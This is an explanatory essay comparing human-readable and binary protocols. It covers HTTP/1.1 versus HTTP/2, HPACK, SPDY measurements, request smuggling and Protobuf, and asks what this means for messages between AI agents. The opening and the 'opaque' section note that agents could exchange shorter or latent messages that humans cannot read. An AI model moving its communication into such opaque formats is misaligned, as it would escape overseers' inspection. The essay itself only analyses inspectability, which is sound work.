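# Human-readable and binary protocols in software engineering, and what they suggest about messages between AI agents

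## What makes a message readable, decodable or opaque

A communication protocol is a set of rules that two programs follow when they exchange messages over a network. The rules define what each message means and how to write it as bytes, using one of two broad kinds of format, text or binary. In a text format, the bytes stand for letters, digits and punctuation, so a person can read a message in any text viewer. In a binary format, the bytes are numbers and codes laid out for machines, and a person needs a tool to read them. Email and the early web used text, while the packets that carry all internet traffic are binary. Engineers have argued over the choice since the early 1970s, usually weighing speed and size against ease of inspection. The debate now extends to AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks and send each other messages as they work. Their designers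 could also make messages shorter or faster, but this would make them harder for people to read.

### One number, several sets of bytes

A byte holds one of 256 values, from 0 to 255. Everything a computer stores or sends, including text, is a sequence of bytes. A text encoding is a table that assigns values to characters. In ASCII, which most later encodings build on, the character 3 has the value 51 and the character 0 has the value 48. A program that writes the number 300 as text therefore sends three bytes with the values 51, 48 and 48.

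In memory, the program needs at least two bytes to store 300, because one byte cannot hold a number that large. With two bytes, the first counts 256s and the second counts the remainder, so 300 is stored as 1 and 44 (1 × 256 + 44). The program can send those bytes unchanged. A text viewer that interprets them as ASCII gets an unprintable character followed by a comma.

Turning data in memory into bytes to send or store is serialization, and the reverse is deserialization. The bytes that travel between the programs are the wire format. One value can have many wire formats:

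| How the program writes 300 | Bytes | What a text viewer shows |
|---|---|---|
| As characters | 3 | 300 |
| As a two-byte integer | 2 | an unprintable character and a comma |
| As the same two bytes in Base64, a way to send binary data through text-only channels | 4 | ASw= |
| As characters with a label, in the text format JSON | 18 | {"timeout_ms":300} |

A receiver cannot tell from the bytes 1 and 44 alone how to interpret them. Many processors put the least significant byte first, and a program that follows that order gets 11,265 instead of 300. Another program might read two separate numbers. Sender and receiver therefore need a schema, a written definition of the message's fields, their names and their types. Here it might be "timeout in milliseconds, two bytes, most significant byte first". Schulzrinne's *Textual vs. Binary Protocols* points out that text avoids the question of byte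 order. But a reader still needs to know what the number is for, since 300 could also be a price. JSON includes the field's name in every message to identify the number, and in the example the label and punctuation take up five times as many bytes as the number.

The receiver also needs a way to find where a message ends. If a program sends 300, 25 and 7 as text with nothing in between, the receiver gets 300257. The rules for marking boundaries are called framing, and *On the Design of Application Protocols* (Rose, 2001) describes three common kinds. SMTP, the protocol for sending email, ends a message with a line that holds a single dot, so both programs must scan every line in case the message itself has a line that begins with one. HTTP, the protocol of the web, states the length of the content in advance, which avoids the scanning but means the sender must determine the length before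 it starts. FTP, the File Transfer Protocol, opens a new connection for each file and closes it at the end, so for small files the set-up time becomes a large part of the total. All three use text commands, so framing is a separate choice from text or binary. However, Schulzrinne notes that a single length that is off by one usually makes a whole binary message unintelligible, while programs that read text can often recover from a mistake.

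### Why early internet protocols were text

The usual explanation for text protocols is that people worked at terminals. APNIC's *Where text protocols came from, and why they're not going anywhere* (2021), a history from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, traces the practice to the teletype, a keyboard and printer connected to a communications line. In the 1970s, people used remote computers by typing into them. On the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, they did this through Telnet, which *Telnet Protocols* (1972) defined as a stream of characters between a terminal and a distant program. Anyone with Telnet could then test a protocol by hand if its commands were words. The APNIC history gives sending an email as an example. The user connects to a mail server by Telnet, types a line that names the sender, another for the recipient, then the message and a dot. After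 most steps, the server returns a number and a short English phrase. Nobody could type messages this way in the protocols underneath, such as those that route packets, because those were binary.

FTP began with binary commands. *The File Transfer Protocol* (Bhushan, Braden and colleagues, 1971) specified that the first byte of a request was a numeric code, such as 1 to retrieve a file or 6 to delete one. Less than five months later, *Another Look at Data and File Transfer Protocols* (Bhushan, 1972) proposed printable words instead. Some people reached the ARPANET through a terminal IMP, a small machine that connected terminals directly to the network and left heavier computing to other machines. These users had no file-transfer program of their own to translate their requests into codes, but with printable words they could type commands directly to a remote server. Bhushan accepted that the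 server would become more complex and expected much wider use in return.

The July 1972 revision, *The File Transfer Protocol* (Bhushan, 1972), made the change, but it describes FTP as "designed mainly for use by programs" and mentions direct typing only as a possibility. Each reply has a code for programs and a string of text for people. Bhushan's April memo had reported that Telnet programs which examined each incoming character managed between 200 and 2,000 bits per second, about a tenth of the rate between the machines' underlying network software. So the July design sends commands as text over Telnet and the file itself over a separate connection, in whatever byte size suits the two machines. The designers thus accepted the slower text processing only for short messages, which a person might need to read.

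### Raymond's argument for text

Three decades later, the programmer Eric Raymond made the habit an explicit principle in *The Art of Unix Programming* (2003), a book about the conventions of Unix programmers. In the section *The Importance of Being Textual*, he argues that people can read, write and edit text without special tools, which matters most when a programmer has to invent test messages or work out what a program has just produced. The first time this happens, he argues, the programmer generally loses as much time as the machine saved by not having to interpret text.

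Text formats also accommodate larger values more easily, because a binary field usually has a fixed width. Internet addresses had 32 bits, and moving to 128 took a major revision of the protocol. In a text format one can write a longer number, though the receiving program may still need a change. Raymond tells a story, which he labels a legend, about airline reservation systems that stored the passenger count in one byte and could not handle the Boeing 747, which could carry more than 255 passengers.

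Raymond also doubts that binary formats save much space. Unix keeps its user accounts in a text file, with one line per user and colons between the fields. A binary format would shrink his sample of that file by about 8%, even on the generous assumption that every user number fits in one byte. With ordinary four-byte integers, the number 300 takes four bytes in binary but three in text. Where size matters, Raymond would compress the text. He also quotes Henry Spencer, who had to move a typesetting program to a new machine in a hurry. The program read its printer descriptions from a binary file, supposedly for speed. Spencer made it read the original text files instead and found the loss of speed negligible.

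Raymond allows two exceptions: data so large that density matters, and tight limits on the time or the number of instructions available to interpret a message. His example of the first is the image format PNG, which he praises as a well-designed binary format. For the second, he quotes Jim Gettys, a designer of X, the system that draws windows on Unix screens. The smallest X request took 4 bytes and about 100 instructions. The smallest HTTP request took about 100 bytes, and an Apache web server developer had been proud to get the work down to 7,000 instructions. The two requests ask for different things, so the seventyfold gap can't be attributed to text alone, but an overhead anywhere near that size would clearly have made a graphics system too slow.

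Parts of the argument are weaker than Raymond makes them sound. The account file is a favourable example because it consists mostly of names and file paths, which are text in any format. Schulzrinne likewise finds the binary advantage small for messages of that kind and larger where numbers and raw data dominate. Raymond's remark that text uses seven of the eight bits in each byte is misleading for numbers. A decimal digit occupies eight bits but carries about 3.3 bits of information, so a file of measurements can shrink by far more than 8%. His praise of PNG also undercuts his claim that binary formats are hard to extend. A PNG file is a series of chunks, each with a name and a length, and the case of the first letter in the name shows whether a program may skip a chunk it does not recognise. New kinds of chunk can therefore be added at any time. Gettys regretted that X had no comparable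 structure. The difficulty of extending binary formats seems to come mostly from designers forgetting to leave room when they are trying to save bytes, which they can avoid.

### Three grades of inspectability

Inspectability is how easily someone other than the sender and the receiver can find out what a message contains. It comes in three grades:

- A message is **readable** if a person can understand it without special tools.
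- It is **decodable** if anyone who has the published rules, the schema and any stored state that the rules require can recover it exactly.
- It is **opaque** if no known procedure recovers its meaning exactly.

Stored state is the information kept from earlier messages. A protocol may send a long string once and afterwards send only a short number that stands for it. HTTP/2, the binary successor to the text version of HTTP, does this with parts of its messages. Someone who starts recording halfway through won't know what the numbers stand for.

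When engineers call a format binary, they nearly always mean that it is decodable. Given the schema, the bytes 1 and 44 yield 300 every time, without anyone having to exercise judgement. A decoder, a tool that follows the published rules to turn a binary message back into text, does this instantly. Without one, reading the messages can take considerable work. A programmer writing in the software magazine Dr. Dobb's set out to build a library for online poker and found that he first needed to write a debugger for the protocol to understand how its binary messages worked. Such a tool only has to be written once, and then everyone who has it can read every message.

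Text needs a decoder too. Bhushan's specification of July 1972 lists machines that packed five characters into a 36-bit word, others that packed four, and IBM machines that used a different character table, so even plain text had to be converted in transit. Text is readable today because almost every computer comes with the same table and a program that applies it. The line between readable and decodable depends on which tools people already have, so it can move.

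Text can also be decodable without being readable. The Base64 string in the table above consists entirely of printable characters, but hardly anyone can see 300 in it. Programmers minify text to save space, by stripping out spaces and cutting names to single letters, and a stranger can no longer tell from {"a":300} that the number is a timeout. Unexplained codes have the same effect. The Unix account file, Raymond's model of transparency, identifies its fields only by their position on the line, so a newcomer has to look up that the third is a user number. Compression, which Raymond recommends when text takes up too much space, also leaves a message only decodable, because a program has to unpack the bytes before anyone can read them.

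An encrypted message is decodable, but only with the key, which is part of the state the decoder needs. In 2001, Rose described HTTP as the first widely used protocol to encrypt its connections. The programs at either end of such a connection hold the keys and recover the text exactly, while an eavesdropper sees only noise, however readable the text was before encryption.

The third grade, opaque, is stricter here than in everyday usage. Raymond, for example, calls the login databases of other operating systems opaque, although the software that uses them can read them. In the strict sense, a message is opaque only if even the engineers at both ends, with every key and specification, cannot translate it exactly. Conventional software rarely produces such messages, because someone decides what each field means before any program sends it. Language models can produce them, because they compute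 with long lists of numbers that come out of training, and no programmer has assigned those numbers a meaning. If one model passes such a list to another, the list is a latent message. An observer can recover every number in it exactly and still have no table for translating the numbers into a statement.

### Four costs

People who argue about formats weigh four things: the bytes sent, the processor time at both ends, the delay before the message arrives and takes effect, and the time people spend building and repairing the system. In April 1972, Bhushan wanted to judge the transfer protocol by similar criteria, which were its speed, the processing it required, its reliability and its ease of use.

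Reducing one of the four often increases another, so calling a format efficient means little without saying which one it reduces. Compression saves bytes but uses processor time. Marking the end of a message lets a program start sending before the message is complete. Giving the length first makes the sender wait until it knows the length but, in Rose's experience, uses far fewer processor cycles. Sending binary data as text adds about a third to its size, by APNIC's estimate, but people did it for years to get files through channels that accepted only text.

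The fourth factor, programmers' time, is the hardest to measure, and the case for text mainly depends on it. One rule in Raymond's book is to conserve programmers' time in preference to machine time. Rose reasoned similarly when he designed BXXP, a general framework for building protocols, and made XML, a wordy text format, the default for its contents. He agreed that more efficient formats existed, but a great many people and tools already worked with XML, and he thought the pain of recreating all that would far outweigh any gain from a new format. The standards group that took over his design kept most of it but changed the default to plain bytes, mainly to make messages smaller.

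## HTTP/1.1 and HTTP/2: how the web moved from text to binary

HTTP was a text protocol until 2015, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, published a binary version, HTTP/2. HTTP/2 kept the meanings of the requests and responses in HTTP/1.1, the text version from the late 1990s, but changed how programs write and send them. Comparing the two versions is therefore close to a direct comparison of text and binary, but HTTP/2 also changed how requests share a connection, which seems to have mattered more for speed than the format did.

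### A request in HTTP/1.1

A browser that wants the front page of a site might send this:

```
GET / HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
Cookie: session=8f2c61d0
```

The first line identifies the requested page by its path, "/", which is the front page. The other lines are headers, which give details about the request. Host names the site, because one server often holds many. Cookie sends back a value the site issued earlier, so that the site can recognise the visitor. A blank line marks the end. The request takes 63 bytes, including the invisible characters that end each line, and anyone can read it or type it by hand.

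The request travels over TCP, which delivers a stream of bytes between machines, complete and in order. In practice, HTTP/1.1 handles one request at a time on each TCP connection. A client may send several requests without waiting (pipelining), but the server has to answer them in order, so one slow response delays those behind it. *HTTP/2* (Thomson and Benfield, 2022), the current version of the standard, describes this as only a partial solution. Browsers instead opened several connections to the same server. The major browsers of 2013 used up to six, according to *How Speedy is SPDY?* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2014), a study of HTTP/2's forerunner. Each connection takes time to set up, and too many can congest the network.

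HTTP/1.1 also requires browsers to send redundant data. A server need not keep a record of earlier requests, so the browser sends the same cookie and description of itself each time. *Designing Headers for HTTP Compression* gives the example of a page that needs 30 requests with about 1 kilobyte of headers each. The browser has to upload 30 kilobytes before all the responses can start. On a new TCP connection, it can send only a small amount of data before waiting for an acknowledgment, so the upload takes many round trips. *http2 explained*, a guide by Daniel Stenberg, who created the download tool curl, points out that some single requests grew too large to fit within that initial limit. Compression could not shrink the headers because HTTP/1.1 allowed it only for the content of a message.

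A text protocol could avoid both problems. It could number its requests so that responses can arrive in any order, and it could let a sender refer back to a header instead of repeating it. HTTP/2 does both in binary.

### The same request in HTTP/2

HTTP/2 grew out of SPDY, an experimental protocol that Google began to deploy in 2009. It divides everything it sends into frames, and each frame starts with a header of nine bytes. The request above fits into one frame, whose header has these fields:

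| Field | Size | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 bits | 34 | 34 bytes follow the frame header |
| Type | 8 bits | 1 | the frame carries HTTP headers |
| Flags | 8 bits | 5 | the headers are complete, and no content follows |
| Reserved | 1 bit | 0 | unused |
| Stream identifier | 31 bits | 1 | the frame belongs to stream 1 |

A stream is one request together with its response. Browsers give their streams odd numbers, so a browser can open stream 1 for the page, stream 3 for an image and stream 5 for a script, all on the same connection. The server can then send a piece of the image, a piece of the script and another piece of the image, which is called multiplexing, and the browser sorts the pieces by their stream identifiers. Unless the receiver allows more, a frame holds at most 16,384 bytes after its header, so a large image can't occupy the connection for long.

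Designers can also add new frame types to HTTP/2 later, much as they can add chunks to a PNG file, because a receiver must ignore any frame whose type it doesn't know. Every client still opens the connection with a fixed text string, which begins "PRI * HTTP/2.0". The designers chose it so that most older servers, which would try to read it as an HTTP/1.1 request, would stop there and not try to process the frames that follow.

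The HTTP headers follow the frame header, compressed with HPACK. HPACK uses two tables. The static table is part of the specification and lists 61 common headers or header names. Entry 2 is the method GET, entry 4 is the path "/", and entry 7 is "https", which means that the connection is encrypted. To send one of these entries, the sender adds 128 to its number and writes the result as a single byte, which gives 130, 132 and 135. Engineers usually write these bytes as 82, 84 and 87 in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation with two digits per byte.

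The sender has to write out the host and cookie values the first time, because no table in a specification could list every site or cookie. For the host, it writes a byte that identifies the header's name and marks the value for storage, then the length, 11, then the characters of "example.com". It does the same for the cookie. Both ends then store the two headers in the dynamic table, which starts empty on each connection and grows with use. The newest entry is always number 62, so the cookie is now entry 62 and the host entry 63. If the browser asks for the page again, it sends five bytes of headers, 82 84 87 bf be, where "bf" stands for the host and "be" for the cookie.

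| | HTTP/1.1 | HTTP/2, with frame header |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 63 bytes | 43 bytes |
| The same request again | 63 bytes | 14 bytes |

In this count, the host and the cookie are sent as ordinary characters the first time, so a text viewer would still show them among the unprintable bytes. HPACK also allows a Huffman code, which gives frequent characters fewer bits and would make the host and cookie unreadable in the viewer too. Not all software supported the full method immediately. Krasnov, in *HPACK*, a post for the network company Cloudflare, reported that the web server nginx lacked parts of it, so Cloudflare wrote them.

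HTTP/2's designers had a security reason for inventing a new header compression method, HPACK. *A Deep Dive into the HTTP/2 Header Compression Algorithm* recounts that SPDY had compressed its headers with DEFLATE, a general-purpose method. DEFLATE shortens any string that has already appeared, even part of a word. An attacker who could insert guesses into a victim's requests and see the size of the encrypted messages could therefore tell when a guess matched part of a secret cookie, because the message would be slightly smaller. HPACK's tables match only whole names and values, so a partly correct guess doesn't make the message smaller.

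A programmer who starts recording an unencrypted connection after the first request lacks the earlier contents of the dynamic table. The programmer can still read the frame headers after finding where a frame begins, and can decode 82, 84 and 87 exactly, because everyone has the static table. But "bf" and "be" point to entries that both programs stored before the recording began, so the programmer can tell that the request has two more headers but not what they are. The programmer learns new headers as the sender adds them, but the old ones stay unknown for as long as the sender refers to them by number.

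The receiving program depends on the same history. It must decompress every block of headers, even for a request it will discard, because the block may change the table. If it fails to decode a block, the standard requires it to close the connection. A person can start reading a log of HTTP/1.1 requests at any line, but an HTTP/2 decoder has to start at the beginning of the connection to be sure of decoding every header.

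### The dispute of January 2013

The working group that developed HTTP/2 argued about readability on its public mailing list. On 20 January 2013, a participant who signed as Pablo wrote that he had just read the SPDY draft and objected to binary data in any part of the headers, because it would make them very difficult to "see". William Chan, a developer of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, answered that people who wanted text could use a utility to generate it.

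Mark Nottingham, who chaired the group, then passed on a rule he had heard from an IETF veteran whose name he had forgotten. As he put it in *The use of binary data in any part of HTTP 2.0* (2013), designers should use text if the protocol can still do everything they need, but they shouldn't let text constrain them if it makes the protocol less valuable. Nottingham agreed with the rule and said the community would therefore need "*excellent* tooling" for analysing and debugging HTTP, and he meant more than an add-on for Wireshark, a program that records and decodes network traffic.

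Tim Bray, an editor of the XML standard, wanted numbers. He wrote that text was well known to be easier to debug, but that he would accept binary if it improved performance substantially. James Snell, another member, gave a preliminary estimate that binary would cut header overhead by about 50%, even before compression, but cautioned that the work was far from finished.

Roberto Peon (2013), one of the designers of SPDY and HPACK, rejected Bray's premise. In his experience, text was no easier to debug than binary. He argued that a short utility can display a binary protocol just as a text editor displays text. Working out how a program will interpret the text takes longer, because the rules often allow more than one reading. He added that the code for binary framing, plus a utility to display the result, was smaller and simpler than the code for most text protocols.

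The next morning, the engineer Eliot Lear (2013) argued in the same thread that text lets people interact with a server without a library, using only "fingers and telnet", and that this had contributed to the success of internet protocols. His counterexample was ASN.1, an older notation for data structures with binary encoding rules. Designers had adopted it partly for speed, but the rules ended up with practically a single implementation, which led to a serious security problem in 2002. He thought it would be bad if HTTP/2 ended up with only a few encoders and decoders. But he treated HTTP as a special case because it was far more complex than email and might need the compression.

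Peon had in mind an engineer who already has the tools and needs to know exactly what a message means, while Lear was thinking of a newcomer who has no tools and wants to get something working. A short utility helps that newcomer only if somebody has already written it. The web of 2013 had few protocol authors in that position compared with the ARPANET of 1972, and large companies that could pay for tools. Both facts favoured Peon's view, at least for HTTP.

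Nottingham also pointed out that the group was debating two separate choices, how to encode the headers and how to mark the boundaries between messages. His own draft for the headers had used text. He thought text could mark the boundaries too, though he suspected it would add a fair amount of size and processing. A protocol with binary frames could therefore have kept the headers readable, which was what Pablo cared about, but the group gave that up mainly to save space.

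### Tools, and what encryption had already hidden

Programmers can still read headers in the old text format because their tools display them that way. Every major browser has a developer panel that lists each request with its headers, curl can print the headers of the requests it sends, and Wireshark can decode HTTP/2. A programmer who debugs a web page therefore rarely needs to know which version the browser used. In the message *What about http 1 must die?*, Jeffries (2025), a developer of the proxy server Squid, expects programs to stop sending HTTP/1 before long but expects its syntax to remain useful as a human-readable display for any HTTP version.

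*HTTP 2.0 marks the end of an era*, a short commentary on the change, describes HTTP/2 traffic as "a stream of opaque bytes". The bytes are decodable by the stricter definition, since these tools recover every header exactly. The commentary's broader point is still fair. The early web used machine resources to keep traffic readable by people, and at the web's later scale this took more resources, though no more people were reading the traffic directly.

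Encryption had weakened the case for text before HTTP/2 arrived. Most web traffic now uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts https connections. Stenberg argues in *http2 explained* that compression and TLS reduce the value of text because nobody would see it in transit anyway. The argument was weaker in 2013, when much of the web was still unencrypted. Help Net Security's *What Cloudflare’s 2025 internet review says about attacks, outages, and traffic shifts* reported that by the end of 2025, encrypted connections carried over 95% of the requests Cloudflare observed.

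Developer panels and curl work equally well with either version of HTTP because they run at one end of the connection, where the software has the encryption keys. Someone who records traffic in between needs to get the keys first. Browsers can write them to a file for this purpose, and Wireshark can then decrypt and decode the traffic. For that person, moving from HTTP/1.1 to HTTP/2 adds little work compared with getting the keys. When Wang and colleagues wanted to examine SPDY's frames, they switched off encryption and left the binary format as it was.

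The move to binary most hurt people who typed requests into Telnet. Encryption had already made this harder, because a plain Telnet session cannot set up an encrypted connection, but a programmer can still type HTTP/1.1 into a tool that handles the encryption. That no longer works with HTTP/2, because hardly anyone can type valid binary frames by hand.

### How much of the speed came from binary

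HTTP/2 put many requests on one connection, stopped repeating headers and switched to binary encoding, all at once. Measurements of the whole protocol are therefore weak evidence about the effect of binary encoding. The best evidence for separating the effects comes from tests of SPDY, which made the same changes.

Google's own tests, in Chromium's *SPDY* white paper, loaded 25 of the 100 most popular websites over simulated home connections that lost 1% of packets. The browser loaded each site ten times. One version of the test used a separate SPDY connection for each domain that a page drew on, and another put everything on a single connection. These were the average loading times without encryption:

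| Home connection | HTTP | SPDY, one connection per domain | SPDY, one connection in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSL, 2 Mbps | 3,112 ms | 2,243 ms | 1,696 ms |
| Cable, 4 Mbps | 2,348 ms | 1,325 ms | 934 ms |

Both SPDY columns use the same binary format, so the difference between them comes from the number of connections. That difference accounts for almost two-fifths of the total gain on DSL and more than a quarter on cable. The rest of the gain comes from multiplexing within each domain, compressed headers and binary encoding, and the test doesn't separate their effects. Google was testing its own protocol in its own laboratory. Most real pages cannot fetch everything over one connection, because their parts come from different companies.

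Wang and colleagues, at the University of Washington, tested SPDY independently in 2013. They first measured transfers without a browser displaying the page, varying network speed, delay, packet loss, and the number and size of objects. SPDY did best with small objects and little loss, and the researchers attributed most of its benefit to its use of a single connection. With large objects and heavy loss, SPDY was slower than HTTP. TCP slows down a connection that loses a packet, so each loss slowed all of SPDY's traffic but only one of HTTP's six connections. The binary format was the same at every loss rate, so it can't explain why the advantage reversed.

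The researchers then replayed full page loads from 200 popular sites, including the delays while the browser runs scripts and works out what to fetch next. SPDY's improvement fell to 7% even in the settings where it helped most, those with less bandwidth and longer delays. A browser can't request an image until it has read the part of the page that mentions it, so there were often few requests to multiplex. On networks with long delays, the worst fifth of pages took at least 6% longer with SPDY than with HTTP. White (2012) had earlier found a worst case in which pages took 3.3 times as long.

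Compressed headers save a large share of the bytes that browsers send. GlobalDots' *HPACK* reports that Cloudflare measured a 53% cut in incoming traffic. That figure is plausible because requests consist mostly of headers, but responses are usually much larger and gain far less. Most of the saving comes from the dynamic table, which lets later requests refer to headers already sent. In the worked example, compact encoding reduced the first request from 63 bytes to 43, and references to stored headers reduced the next one to 14. The contrast would be much greater with a 1,000-byte cookie, which is text in either version and takes most of its 1,000 bytes the first time, but only a byte or so in later HTTP/2 requests. A text protocol could also use stored references, though they would take a few more characters.

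The remaining benefit of binary encoding itself is simpler processing that takes less computation. A program can use the length in the first three bytes of an HTTP/2 frame to find where the next frame starts, while a program that reads HTTP/1.1 has to search for line ends and allow for optional spaces. Peon said that binary parsers were faster and used less memory, but neither Google nor Wang and colleagues measured this separately. Nottingham had warned that measuring it would be difficult, because the gain depends on each implementation and on how its operator uses it. The gain may be substantial for a company that processes millions of requests per second, but the shared connection probably mattered more to the person waiting for a page.

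HTTP/3, which the IETF standardised in 2022, fits this reading. HTTP/2 runs over TCP, which delivers bytes strictly in order, so one lost packet holds up every stream on the connection, including those whose data has already arrived. HTTP/3 replaces TCP with QUIC, a newer transport protocol that tracks each stream separately and always encrypts. The designers were again trying to improve how requests share a connection. The choice between text and binary played no part in the change, because both versions are binary.

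### Who still sends text

White concluded in 2012 that SPDY was most useful where one organisation provides the servers, the client software and the content. Google had its own browser and some of the most visited sites, so it could deploy SPDY without waiting for anyone else. Other sites followed partly through content delivery networks, companies whose servers pass a website's pages on to its visitors. Many websites also load material from outside services, and HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how websites are built, notes that those services either support HTTP/2 or use a delivery network that does. A site's owner could therefore get a binary protocol without rewriting the site or even knowing about the change.

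Cloudflare, one of the largest content delivery networks, counted the HTTP versions of the requests it received in 2025. HTTP/2 carried 50% of them, HTTP/1.x (mostly HTTP/1.1) carried 29%, and HTTP/3 carried 21%. The shares had hardly changed since 2024.

More recent figures come from TechnologyChecker's *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), a vendor's analysis of Cloudflare's public data. From July to September 2026, HTTP/2 carried 52.5% of requests, HTTP/1.x 27.4% and HTTP/3 20.2%. On Cloudflare's revised historical series, the share of HTTP/1.x rose slightly from 26.6% in the third quarter of 2025, while HTTP/3 fell by 2.8 points. Comparing the new figures with those from before the revision would wrongly show HTTP/1.x falling by a point and a half. The figures for the latest quarter are provisional.

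Automated programs account for much of the remaining text-based traffic. Bots made 35.5% of requests in that quarter, up from 30.1% a year earlier, and TechnologyChecker attributes the persistence of HTTP/1.x largely to the older software libraries they use. Singapore, which has many data centres, had one of the highest shares of HTTP/1.x, at 60%. Most of its connections used current encryption, which old and neglected systems would be unlikely to support. Data from people's browsers also support this explanation. *HTTP protocol mix (2026)*, which covers phone visits to about 95,000 sites in the first quarter of 2026, found only 10.6% of requests on HTTP/1.1.

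So the readable format is now most common in traffic from scripts, which people are least likely to read, while browsers mostly use binary. Scripts mostly haven't had a reason to change, since one that makes a request every few minutes gains little from multiplexing, and a basic version of HTTP/1.1 is easy to implement. Being able to read the messages may still help the programmer who writes such a script, but the figures don't show whether scripts keep HTTP/1.1 for that reason or because nobody has changed them. The figures also leave out traffic inside companies' own networks, where many programs use HTTP/2 through gRPC, a system that lets one program call functions in another.

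### When two servers split the same text differently

Peon's remark about ambiguity concerned the time programmers spend debugging, but it has since become more important for security. HTTP/1.1 sends requests one after another over a connection with no separator, so each server has to work out for itself where a request ends. One header gives the length of the content. Another indicates that the content will arrive in pieces, each preceded by its own length. If neither header is present, the request has no content.

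Large websites usually have a front-end server that receives requests from many visitors and forwards them over a shared connection to a back-end server, which produces the pages. If an attacker sends a request that states two conflicting lengths, or one length in a slightly malformed way, the two servers can read different lengths from it. The front-end server forwards what it treats as a single request, but the back-end server ends that request earlier and treats the leftover bytes as the start of the next one. If the next request comes from another visitor, the attacker's text is added to the front of it. This attack, called request smuggling, can send visitors to a malicious site or let the attacker take over their accounts.

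Every byte of such a message can be plain text. A person who reads a recording sees exactly what the attacker sent but still can't tell what it means, because that depends on which server reads it. The person also needs to know the parsing rules that each server actually follows, including its mistakes, and the text doesn't contain them. Schulzrinne favoured text partly because programs can often recover from errors in it. Request smuggling exploits that tolerance, because two servers that recover from the same error in different ways no longer agree on what the message means.

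*HTTP/1.1 must die* (Kettle, 2025) describes how common the problem remains. James Kettle directs research at PortSwigger, a company that makes security testing tools, and had been publishing on request smuggling since 2019. In 2025 his methods and tools earned over $200,000 in two weeks from companies that pay researchers to report flaws. The largest case began when another researcher, Wannes Verwimp, noticed that an attack on one site was redirecting people trying to visit others, including banks. The flaw was inside Cloudflare's network and, by Kettle's count, exposed over 24 million websites to a complete takeover.

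Cloudflare's *Resolving a request smuggling vulnerability in Pingora* describes a bug in the part of the company's proxy software that answers requests from stored copies of pages. When the software found a stored copy, it replied without reading the rest of the request. Any unread bytes stayed on the connection, and the software interpreted them as the next request. The length in the request was valid and unambiguous, so the error was in the software, but HTTP/1.1 made it dangerous because nothing in the leftover bytes identified them as part of an old message. Cloudflare stopped sending traffic to the faulty component within 22 hours of the report and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug.

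In HTTP/2, each frame has its length in a fixed place, and its type and stream identifier show what it belongs to. Leftover content would arrive in frames marked as content for an earlier stream, so a server could not mistake them for a new request. Kettle therefore argues that HTTP/2 almost eliminates this class of attack if servers use it along the whole path, including between the front end and the back end. The benefit comes from having one rule for length, which a text protocol could also have. But binary framing made it natural to start again with a single fixed field, and HTTP/1.1 would be hard to tighten now without breaking old clients. Amazon's cloud service, for example, told Kettle that it would leave one flaw unpatched by default for this reason, though customers can change the setting.

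Many sites use HTTP/2 only between the browser and the front-end server, which converts each request to HTTP/1.1 for the back end. Kettle considers this more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because the conversion adds HTTP/2's own request length to those the servers might already interpret differently. If the front end uses the frame's length but copies a conflicting length header into the HTTP/1.1 request, the back end may use the header instead. Adoption figures can hide this conversion because they count only the version the browser used.

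Jeffries thinks that Kettle overstates the case. He calls the flaws theoretical, says they need badly designed software, and argues that a server avoids several of them if it follows the standard's security requirements. Squid had fixed or worked around all the cases he recognised. This is fair for one carefully maintained program, but the Cloudflare flaw was not theoretical, and a chain of servers is only safe if they all interpret requests the same way. Cloudflare later disclosed further smuggling flaws in the same proxy software, again because it interpreted HTTP/1 requests in ways the standard does not allow. Cloudflare's own traffic was not exposed that time, but other companies that use the software could have been.

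## JSON and Protocol Buffers inside data centres

HTTP/2 changed how programs write a message's headers but not its content, so two servers can still send each other JSON over a binary protocol. Large companies have mostly chosen the format of the content separately. Google uses Protocol Buffers (Protobuf), a binary format that it developed for its own services and later published. LinkedIn switched from JSON to Protobuf but kept its existing connections and software framework, so its figures come closer than those for HTTP/2 to showing the effect of a binary format alone.

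### One record in 23 bytes and in 8

A record that holds the number 150 and the name Ada takes 23 bytes in JSON:

```
{"id":150,"name":"Ada"}
```

To send it in Protobuf, a programmer first writes a schema:

```
message Person {
  int32 id = 1;
  string name = 2;
}
```

The 1 and 2 are field numbers, which replace the field names in every message. A compiler turns the schema into code for the programmer's language, and that code writes the record as eight bytes, which are 08 96 01 12 03 41 64 61 in hexadecimal.

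| Byte | Decimal value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 08 | 8 | field 1, a variable-length integer |
| 96 | 150 | 22, plus 128 to show that another byte follows |
| 01 | 1 | one more 128 |
| 12 | 18 | field 2, a value with its length in front |
| 03 | 3 | three bytes follow |
| 41 64 61 | 65, 100, 97 | the letters A, d, a |

Each field starts with a tag, which combines the field number with a wire type, a code the receiver uses to find the end of the value. The rule in *Encoding*, the official description of the Protocol Buffers format, amounts to multiplying the field number by eight and adding the wire type. The ID is field 1 with wire type 0, a variable-length integer, so its tag is 1 × 8 + 0 = 8. The name is field 2 with wire type 2, a value preceded by its length, so its tag is 2 × 8 + 2 = 18. Two other wire types mark four-byte and eight-byte values, and the remaining two are obsolete.

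A variable-length integer, or varint, uses seven bits of each byte for the number and the eighth to show whether another byte follows. The sender writes the lowest seven bits first. Since 150 is 1 × 128 + 22, the first byte holds 22 and the second holds 1. Setting the eighth bit of the first byte adds 128 to it, which happens to give 150 again, so the two bytes are 150 and 1. For 300, which is 2 × 128 + 44, they are 172 and 2.

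Almost all of the saving comes from removing the field names and punctuation, rather than from writing the values in binary. The values take six bytes in JSON (150 and Ada) and five in Protobuf. The names, quotation marks, colons, comma and braces take 17 bytes in JSON, and Protobuf replaces them with two tags and a length. A text format could save most of this too. If both programs agree that the ID comes first and the name second, they can send the JSON list [150,"Ada"], which takes 11 bytes. But a reader who doesn't know the agreed order can't tell what 150 is, so the list is no more self-explanatory than a line of the Unix account file.

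Numbers can even take more space in Protobuf than in JSON. An int32 field encodes every negative number in ten bytes, plus the tag, while −2 takes two characters in JSON. For fields that are often negative, Protobuf offers a separate type, sint32. It doubles zero and positive numbers, and encodes a negative number as twice its absolute value minus one. So 1 becomes 2, −1 becomes 1 and −2 becomes 3, and small numbers of either sign fit into one byte. The message doesn't record which of the two types the sender used, so the receiver has to know it already.

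### Reading the eight bytes without the schema

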